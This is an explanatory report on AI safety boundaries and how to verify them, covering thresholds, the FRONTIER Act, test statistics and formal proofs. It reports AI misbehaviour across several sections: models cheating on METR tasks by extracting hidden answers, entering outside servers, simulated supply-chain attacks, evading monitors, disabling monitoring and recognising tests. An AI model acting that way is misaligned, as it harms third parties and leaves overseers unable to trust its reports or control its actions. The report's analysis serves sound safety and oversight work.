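OpenAI's cyber levels depend on how well defended the target is. In the 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it succeeds against hardened systems with little or no human help.

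Companies also measure risk against different baselines. OpenAI's High level for biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so the standard doesn't move. Meta asks how far its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If that means giving help beyond what other models already provide, the second company to release a dangerous model might never cross its own threshold. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

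Testers can measure a model's capabilities once it exists, and often during training, so they can give a warning before release. An outside checker needs access to the model and considerable skill, and must still decide what counts as "meaningful" help. Tests can miss an ability that better tools would bring out. They can also overstate the danger, because a model that answers every virology exam question may be little use to a novice who cannot keep a cell culture alive.

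Developers who follow the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that their model has not reached. If the model reaches the top tier, the developer has to add a higher one, so there is always a boundary the model has not crossed. The developer decides how far beyond the model's current capabilities to set that boundary.

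### Estimated risk

People care about a capability because of what might follow from it, and a risk threshold limits that directly. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung give the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. The usual measure is

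R = p × S,

where p is the probability of the harm over some period and S is its severity. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that costs $1 billion gives an expected loss of $10 million a year.

The product can be the same for very different dangers. One chance in 100 of killing 100 people and one chance in a million of killing a million both come to one expected death. A regulator that is more worried about the second can set a separate limit on probability at each level of severity. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020) includes a chart of this kind, which plots how often accidents happen against the number of people they kill. Between the chart's unacceptable and acceptable regions is one labelled ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable", where an operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions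 would be unreasonably expensive.

No AI company has published a definite safety boundary. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The companies often use words like "severe" and "acceptable" in their policies without saying how to measure them. The scores involve some subjective judgement, but it is easy to check that a policy is missing a number.

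Even if the companies had a number, they would have trouble applying it. To estimate the chance of a reactor accident, engineers work backwards from the accident to the component failures and human errors that could together cause it, assign each a probability, and combine the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues explain that this works poorly for AI because it is hard to list the failures in advance, and researchers have few ways to assign probabilities to the scenarios they can describe and disagree about both the steps and the numbers. Existing methods for cybersecurity assume human attackers whose habits are fairly stable. Analysts can ask experts to fill the gaps, but well-calibrated estimates are hard to get. The EU's code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no consensus on what that is.

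An outsider can examine the reasoning behind a risk estimate, but has almost no record of past catastrophes to compare it with. An estimate that is too low lets a dangerous model through, and one that is too high blocks a harmless model. Either mistake may go unnoticed. Koessler and her co-authors think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend using risk thresholds to decide where to set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. This seems right for now, although the choice of capability thresholds then involves the same guesswork, where it is less visible.

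Jackson and colleagues describe a newer method that produces a range of risk instead of a single probability. A range is precise enough if all of it falls on one side of the boundary.

### Weighing risk against benefit

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The verifier could recommend corrections and the developer would have to report its response, but the bill's section on verification does not oblige the developer to reach those levels. The bill defines acceptable levels as mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will materially contribute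 to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

In its simplest form, the test is

q × B > p × H,

where B is the value of the benefits, q is the chance of getting them, H is the size of the catastrophe, and p is its probability with the safeguards in place. No value of p or H fails the test by itself. Suppose two models each carry a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe, an expected loss of $500 million a year. If one brings expected benefits of $20 billion a year and the other $300 million, the first passes and the second fails, though they are equally dangerous. The second developer could pass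 by finding more customers, without improving its safeguards at all, provided that the extra use did not add as much risk.

The definition also has no equivalent of the railway chart's middle region. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would halve the risk from the first model. The model's benefits already outweigh its risk, so a verifier could not use the definition to call the safeguard necessary. Under ALARP, the developer would have to install it.

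There is a good reason to consider benefits, since a limit that ignored them might keep out a model that would save more lives than it endangered. But then the boundary is no longer a red line, and it becomes much harder to verify. To apply the definition, a verifier would have to estimate:

- the benefits of a model that customers may not have used yet, largely from the developer's own forecasts;
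- how much of that benefit people would get anyway from a rival's model, if the comparison is with what would otherwise happen;
- the probability of each kind of catastrophe after the safeguards have done their work;
- how bad each catastrophe would be, since 51 deaths and five million both count as catastrophic;
- an exchange rate between lives and money.

The bill does not say how to convert deaths and injuries into dollars. If its two harm figures were treated as equivalent, they would imply $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured. The definition also does not take into account who gets the benefits and who bears the risk. A software company's customers could enjoy nearly all of B, while the patients of a hospital that had never heard of the model could suffer most of H. The word "ensure" might require a margin for error, but the definition does not say how large.

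The bill's emergency power is closer to a fixed limit. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use after finding that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", regardless of the model's benefits. Defying the order could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the sponsors' *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). But "imminent" means only "present or impending", so the Secretary would still have to decide how probable a catastrophe must be.

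### What the system does

A conduct boundary forbids particular acts. An agent that enters a computer without the owner's permission has crossed it, whatever the agent's test scores. A log entry or a complaint from the owner may prove this, and an outsider can follow either without knowing how the model works. After the Hugging Face break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

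The warning comes after an agent breaks the rule, but often before serious harm. An agent that guesses a default password and does nothing further has still broken it, so some trivial acts will set off alarms. A more dangerous agent may have a clean record because it has never had an opportunity to break the rule, or because it hid the evidence.

Drafters also have to decide whether bad behaviour provoked in a test counts as an incident. Developers deliberately provoke such behaviour to study it, and having to report every instance would give them a reason to test less. The FRONTIER Act's list of "critical safety incidents" includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". The list also includes loss of control, but the bill does not define this term or make an exception for tests.

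The AI Kill Switch Act has a broader exception. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve a system that the company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have covered that break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill. An exception that applied only to what happens inside the test environment would protect honest testing without exempting an agent that got out.

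### Harm that has happened

The FRONTIER Act mostly uses its figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define which future harms matter, but its list of critical safety incidents applies them to actual harm by including harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A developer would have to report such an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

A boundary based on actual harm requires no forecast, and deaths are fairly easy to count, but attributing them to a model is harder. If criminals used a model to help shut down a power station, investigators would need the model's logs and some idea of what the criminals could have done without it before they could say it had "materially" contributed.

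A thousand frauds that cost $2 million each add up to $2 billion, but none of them crosses a harm boundary applied to each incident separately. The same break-in could cost $10 million at a company with good backups and $2 billion at one without them, so whether it crosses the boundary depends partly on the victim. A harm boundary still helps in deciding who pays and finding out what went wrong, but it cannot prevent the harm that triggers it.

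### One model, five measurements

Suppose a company builds a model called Larch with 200 billion weights and trains it on 30 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Reinforcement learning adds another 2.4 × 10²⁵, for a total of 6 × 10²⁵.

Testers then give Larch a set of hacking tools. It carries out complete attacks on reasonably well-defended practice networks in 12 of 20 attempts, but fails against hardened ones. During one test, it guesses the password of a server outside the company and searches it for the answers. It damages nothing, but the server's owner spends $15,000 on an investigation.

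Suppose a regulator sets the risk threshold at a one-in-1,000 chance per year that Larch will enable an attack costing more than $1 billion. Analysts estimate that between 2 and 20 serious attempts a year will get past the company's safeguards, that 1% to 10% of them will succeed, and that 0.1% to 1% of the successes will cost that much. Multiplying the low figures gives a yearly chance of one in 50,000, and multiplying the high ones gives about one in 50. Each estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 1,000.

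| Boundary | Finding | Has Larch crossed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute: EU trigger of 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ operations | Yes |
| Compute: FRONTIER Act trigger of 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁵ operations | No |
| Capability: OpenAI's High level for cyber | 12 complete attacks in 20 attempts | Yes |
| Capability: OpenAI's Critical level for cyber | Fails against hardened networks | No |
| Risk: at most one chance in 1,000 a year | Between one in 50,000 and one in 50 | Nobody can tell |
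| Conduct: no entry without the owner's permission | Entered an outside server | Yes |
| Harm: more than 50 people or $1 billion | $15,000 | No |

If the FRONTIER Act covered Larch, the bill's weighing of expected benefits against expected losses would add another answer. If each large attack costs $2 billion, even the highest estimate gives an expected loss of only $40 million a year. Larch's expected benefits are $500 million, so it passes easily. But if the analysts add one chance in 200 of a $200 billion attack, the expected loss rises by $1 billion a year. Larch then fails because of the rarest event in the model, whose probability the analysts know least about.

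The measurements are all accurate, so better testing would not make the first and last rows agree. A regulator could use compute to choose which models to test, capability to decide what safeguards they need, and conduct to decide when to investigate. But a mistake in the first step would affect the other two. A regulator that tested only models above 10²⁶ operations would have no reason to examine Larch until the owner of the server complained. With a trigger at 10²⁵, it would test Larch along with some harmless models. An unnecessary test does much less harm than missing a model like Larch, so a compute trigger used only to choose which models to test should be low, and the regulator should be able to lower it further as training methods improve.

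## Can testing show that a system is inside the boundary?

One success is enough to prove that a model can do a task, but a model that fails every time may only have been given a weak test. For example, the imaginary model Larch reached OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity by breaking into practice networks, but its failures against hardened networks don't prove that it is below the Critical level.

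A safety boundary is hard to check because the claim that needs checking is usually a negative one, that the system does not cross it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists the "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the challenges of verifying agreements on AI. Testing can still make a negative claim more believable, and how much more depends on how well the testers carry out each step.

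### From a threat to a decision

A capability evaluation has six steps. Testers first write a threat model, which describes who might use the AI system to do what harm, and how. They then choose a proxy task for the harmful act, because they can't let a model attack a real hospital, for example. They elicit the model's best performance, score its attempts and compare the score with the threshold. Finally, somebody decides what to do about the result.

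A threat model can include only dangers that somebody has thought of. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built one of its newest tests around attacks that AI agents had already carried out on public software. AISI says testers must also spot failures that no earlier model has shown, and calls this "an urgent and open technical question" (quoted in Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

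The proxy task may be easier or harder than the real one. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the public hacking puzzles AISI used to adapt lacked realism and complexity and did not represent the monitoring that defenders use. AISI now builds cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks.

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The model starts connected to the network but without login details, and has to take control of the research computers. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberate route for the model to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*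 reports that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the range was easier to attack than a real target. Nobody was watching the network for intruders, an important Windows security feature was off, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that helped review the design, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.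 The test shows what the models can do in the range, but it is less clear which real networks resemble it.

Biology needs a different kind of proxy, because the question there is how much a model helps a person in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without their safety filters. The staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

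Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit, so this result does not show that the models didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled a novice's chances or cut them by about three-quarters. In an analysis devised after the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold benefit, but the interval for that estimate also included no benefit. People with AI tended to get further through the procedures even when they did not finish.

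The participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. More skilled users might have got more from the same models, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

For agents, elicitation can be as simple as allowing more computing time. AISI let Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens on its earlier ranges, and reports that performance was still improving at that limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, so a tester who stopped every run at 70 million would have recorded at least half of the successful runs as failures.

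Scoring sounds like the easy part, but METR (2026) had serious trouble with it when testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR counts such attempts:

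| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given; the estimate is far outside the reliable range |

No way of handling these attempts is clearly right. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly. A score of zero may therefore underrate it. Excluding the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. If the boundary concerned hacking instead of ordinary programming, the theft itself might count as a success. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability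 evaluations too.

METR still had to assess whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It judged that the model had not, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This judgement was sensible, but the trend helps only if the new model resembles its predecessors, and a boundary is meant partly to catch models that don't.

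Comparing a system's abilities with a threshold is much easier after the system succeeds at a task. When OpenAI investigated Astra's hacking ability, the model broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. No single observation could have shown that Astra was below the threshold, so OpenAI had to tighten its controls in August, before it knew whether Astra met it.

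### What a clean record is worth

Statistics can put a number on how much reassurance a clean record gives. Suppose that a model does something forbidden with probability p each time someone uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no violations in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Testers with a clean record want to know how large p could still be. By convention, they rule out any value that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

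(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, after n independent trials without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, the violation rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that would be 10,000 violations a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the 3,000 runs cannot show that.

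Two recent tests of GPT-6 Astra had longer clean records. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model for deception and sabotage. Astra did not falsify any data labels in 20,000 runs of a simulated research task in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. OpenAI also re-created 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's work, and its automated monitor raised no flags at the highest level of severity. The rule of three gives these bounds:

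| Clean trials | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations a day at 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 20,000 (Apollo's task) | 1 in 6,700 | 1,500 |
| 54,218 (OpenAI's re-created tasks) | 1 in 18,000 | 550 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | One every 100 days |

Aviation engineers work to targets like one in a billion, but no AI laboratory will run the three billion careful tests needed to show a rate that low. The bounds for Astra also assume that the monitor or grader detected every violation.

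Capability tests usually involve far fewer attempts. If a model fails to break into a network in all ten attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 26%. (This figure comes from the exact equation because the shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials.) An attacker who ran a model with that success rate 20 times would have a more than 99% chance of getting in at least once. Ten failed attempts therefore provide almost no assurance against an attacker who can keep trying.

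### Why an attacker changes the sum

Testers can easily overestimate how many independent trials they have. If they run 30 prompts 100 times each, they learn about only 30 situations from 3,000 runs. Violations in ordinary use can also come in groups. A bank's software might send a model the same badly worded request every night, and if the model mishandles it once, it will probably do so again.

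An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to one request in 100,000. Testers who chose 3,000 requests at random would have a 97% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But an attacker learns from each refusal and changes the request until it works. The attacker can then reuse that request or share it, so the violation rate for the people using it may be close to 100%, whatever the average over everyone else's requests.

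This problem also arises in practice. In February 2026, AISI described an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests, and said it worked against the best-defended systems. Once someone finds such an input, anyone who has it can reproduce a violation that was previously rare.

Testers can allow for this by measuring how well a model resists repeated attacks. In one of OpenAI's tests, automated attackers adapt to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Results for single attempts can look much better. In another test, Astra resisted malicious instructions hidden in outside material 99.79% of the time. If every attempt were independent, an attacker with 1,000 tries would still have an 88% chance of getting through at least once, and an attacker who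 learned from failed attempts should do better. OpenAI has other safeguards around the model, so this is not an estimate of how often attackers defeat the whole product.

### Tests that a model recognises

Models may behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo looked for signs of detection in Astra's chain of thought, the text a model produces while it works through a problem. At a high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Rates were lower on OpenAI's re-created coding tasks, at 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original work, which a mixture of models did, the rate was 0.76%.

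These figures count only awareness expressed in a model's output, so the true rates may be higher. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the three days it had for testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. That judgement also applies to the 20,000 clean runs. The bound of one in 6,700 is sound for Apollo's simulated task, but nobody knows whether it holds in situations the model treats as real.

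AISI's September results raise the opposite difficulty, because the model misbehaved in those tests. AISI gave models hard hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated the outside world, so nothing real was at risk, and AISI turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

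OpenAI's system card, published earlier in September, gives a lower count for Astra in AISI's supply-chain evaluation, 60 of 499 runs (12%). The wording of the instructions had a larger effect than whatever explains that difference. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to two of 500. A company whose instructions were vague about internet access could therefore see thirty times as many attacks as a company using the same model with explicit instructions.

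Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the test results are weak evidence of what it would do on a real network. AISI is not willing to assume that Astra attacks only in those cases. In earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before attacking targets outside their instructions.

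When a test measures a propensity, therefore, neither a success nor a failure proves how the system will behave in use. Astra's simulated attacks are good evidence that it can plan and carry out the steps, but they do not prove that it would do so in a customer's office, and the low count under explicit instructions does not rule it out.

A drop in observed misbehaviour can be hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to avoid detection. In OpenAI's re-created tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. OpenAI regards this as a sign of better alignment. It found a gap of about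 the same size among tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, which supports that reading. However, OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought had become less useful for detecting misbehaviour, which weakens this support.

### Better tests and narrower claims

Testers can reduce the doubt about a negative result by trying harder to get a positive one, for example by allowing more computing time, supplying better tools, removing safeguards or having an expert guide the model. AISI thinks such help could have improved the results on Zero Energy. Testers need only do better than the attackers in their threat model, although still more effort might always reveal an ability. If they spend ten times what a criminal gang could afford and still see no success, the remaining worry is mainly about attackers with more money or skill, such as governments.

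Stronger elicitation also makes the test more dangerous. AISI sometimes gives models access to the open internet and disables some safety filters to find out what they can do. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access.

A safety margin can allow for abilities that testers failed to bring out, but it is useful only if the measurement is already fairly good. If a developer considers a 50% success rate on some set of tasks dangerous, and knows that new tools have raised earlier models' scores by up to 20 percentage points after release, it can impose its safeguards at 30%. It can also act on the upper end of a confidence interval instead of the best estimate. Under METR's usual scoring, that would mean treating GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon as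 40 hours instead of 11.3. But with the cheating attempts left out, the upper end is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, which would put the model over almost any boundary.

Margins also shrink as models improve. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that in a later test, a model solved a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Zero Energy fell by December. A margin that looked large for one generation of models could be too small for the next, so testers have to repeat their work with each new model and whenever much better tools appear.

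They can also limit the claim to what was tested. If they report that Larch failed to break into hardened networks in 20 attempts, with 100 million tokens for each, a listed set of tools and no human help, an outsider could check the result by repeating the test, which is impossible for a general claim that Larch cannot break into such networks. A customer who connects better tools can also see from the report that the result no longer applies. Jackson and colleagues describe a method of risk assessment that requires assessors to document their assumptions and uncertainty in this way. However, the verified claim covers only part of what people are worried about, and somebody has to notice when an assumption stops being true.

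Testing can continue during deployment, when the conditions are real. OpenAI came closer to this by re-creating tasks. It kept the earlier part of each conversation, had Astra produce the next turn, and used another model to imitate the tools' responses. When a judge model compared an original run with a re-created one, it mistook Astra's re-creation for the original 42.6% of the time. The imitation was good but not perfect, since a judge that could not tell them apart would have been wrong 50% of the time. OpenAI also monitors Astra whenever customers use it with tools, although testers who instructed the model to evade the company's internal monitors found that it sometimes could.

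Experts disagree about how much to rely on evidence from real use. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, as saying that auditors must "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, objects that sampling does not let anyone anticipate new problems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying incidents inside the developer's company, which can give evidence from real work before the public has the model.

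Steinhardt's objection is less serious when people can repair the harm. A developer could first release a model to a small group, and 30,000 uses without a detected violation would put an upper bound of about one in 10,000 on the violation rate for that group's kind of work. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the trial would produce about 30 violations, and the developer could fix the problem before 10 million people a day used the model. The method does not suit a danger like an engineered pandemic, where a single violation could cause irreparable harm.

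## Can safety be proved or argued for where testing falls short?

If one failure could start a pandemic, a developer needs more than a record of passed tests to be confident that a system is safe. Engineers of critical computer systems face the same problem, and they don't solve it by testing more. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers need a near-complete understanding of how a system works and what could go wrong to meet a target such as less than one failure in a billion demands. Nobody understands a large AI model that well, because its inner workings come from training rather than design. Developers can still try to prove that some part of the system stays inside the safety boundary, or combine several kinds of evidence into an argument that other people can challenge.

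### What a proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system always meets a requirement. It needs a precise statement of the requirement, called a specification, and a mathematical description of the system. The proof shows that any system that behaves as described meets the specification.

Suppose that the developer of Larch, the imaginary model with 200 billion weights, is worried about theft. At two bytes per weight, the file is 400 gigabytes. The developer installs a gateway between its computers and the internet, and specifies that no more than 1 gigabyte may leave each day, so that copying the weights would take more than a year. The gateway runs a short program:

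1. At midnight, set a counter S to 0.
2. When a computer tries to send a file of x gigabytes, check whether S + x ≤ 1.
3. If so, add x to S and send the file. Otherwise, block it.

The proof that S never exceeds 1 is by induction. S starts the day at 0. Suppose it is at most 1 before some request. If the gateway blocks the file, S stays the same. If the gateway sends the file, S becomes S + x, which the program has just checked is at most 1. Either way, S is at most 1 after the request, and the same reasoning applies to every later request.

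The proof covers every possible sequence of requests, including those an attacker would choose, which no amount of testing could do. But it covers only the program as described. If two computers each send 1 gigabyte at the same instant, a real gateway might check both files before it updates the counter, and 2 gigabytes would leave. If a faulty computer reported a file's size as −1, S would fall and make room for more data. Engineers can address both problems by proving the result for a more detailed description.

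Checking other assumptions requires inspecting the building. The proof does not show that all outgoing data passes through the gateway, and an employee could carry the weights out on a disk. Even a flawless proof about one filter does not rule out gaps elsewhere. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi) recounts that in September 2026 an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

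The specification can also be too weak. A list of stolen passwords or the code for a cyberattack easily fits within one gigabyte, so an agent could attack a hospital without invalidating the proof.

### Proofs about neural networks

The gateway is easy to verify because a person wrote it in three steps. Proving something about an AI model means reasoning about its learned weights. In one common design, each neuron passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. A network of n such neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive ones, so 30 neurons can produce about a billion cases.

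Verification software avoids checking most of these cases by calculating a range for each neuron's output and passing the ranges from layer to layer. This saves work but loses information. If two neurons both output x, and x lies between 0 and 1, the difference between their outputs is always 0. Software that keeps only the ranges can establish only that the difference lies between −1 and 1. Over many layers, the ranges can become too wide to prove anything useful.

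Researchers most often prove local robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular input cannot change the result. For example, they might prove that no slight change in brightness makes an image classifier misread one photograph of a stop sign. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an undated overview, says that such proofs reach networks of about a million neurons in specialised cases. That figure is rough, but frontier language models are much larger. Local robustness is also too narrow for a safety boundary. A proof that a model still refuses a dangerous request after someone changes three letters does not cover the same request reworded.

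### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees about what an AI system does to the world. Their programme, whose supporters include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
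- A verifier, in this case a piece of software and not an outside body, produces a certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The certificate may be a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The verifier can check each output before anyone uses it, so it doesn't have to analyse the AI system itself. For example, a large, opaque model could design the control program for a robot arm, and the verifier would need to prove only that this small program never moves the arm into a person. Engineers already write specifications for collision avoidance and medical device software.

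Critics object that no one can model the physical world well enough to prove that an AI system is safe. Biology has no complete set of rules, and even with one, a proof would still need accurate data about the starting conditions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that scientists don't know the function of about 40% of human RNA, and calls the modelling of biology that some proposals need "wildly past the state of the art". Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

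Their answer is to include the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million and an agent takes 100,000 steps, the guarantee is about 90%. A guarantee of 99.9% would need an ε of about one in 100 million. Showing that ε is this small from observation alone would take about 300 million error-free comparisons of the world model with reality, by the rule of three. So the proof moves the sampling problem from the AI system to the world model. This can be worthwhile, because researchers can test a world model without running a dangerous AI and can reuse it for the next system.

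Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could seriously endanger humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require the world to be predictable enough to model. But a verifier has to rule out every route to harm, and that takes a more complete model than an attacker needs to find one route that works.

Specifying harm is the other main difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. They propose measurable substitutes suited to each setting, such as a limit on how dangerous a molecule from an automated laboratory may be.

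Because human behaviour is hard to predict, they suggest that the world model could list everything a person might do and the verifier could require safety in every case. This would work for a robot arm that stops whenever someone comes near. It would work badly for an email assistant, because of the difficulty Narayanan and Kapoor raised about phishing. The verifier would reject almost every email with an attachment unless the list left out recipients who open malicious attachments.

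Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to make proofs much easier to produce. That would help the verifier, but people would still have to decide whether the world model was accurate and whether the specification captured what they cared about.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the programme "speculative" and prefer to surround an AI system with simpler guards that engineers can verify with ordinary methods. The upload gateway is such a guard, and it works however the AI behaves, as long as nothing can bypass it. This approach is harder to apply when the guard must interpret its input. A program can count gigabytes, but judging whether a chemistry answer would help a poisoner would probably require another AI model. A guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles has the same problem, because it must first detect them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several layers of different guards,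 with simple, verified ones underneath. A developer that wants a provable boundary should therefore define it by things a simple program can measure, such as network connections, money or data sent.

### A safety case for Larch

Many of the most important claims, including that a model lacks a dangerous ability, have no simple measure. For these, a developer can make a safety case, which consists of a claim, the evidence, and an argument connecting them. The argument has to be defensible (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), so reviewers search for reasons it might fail, called defeaters.

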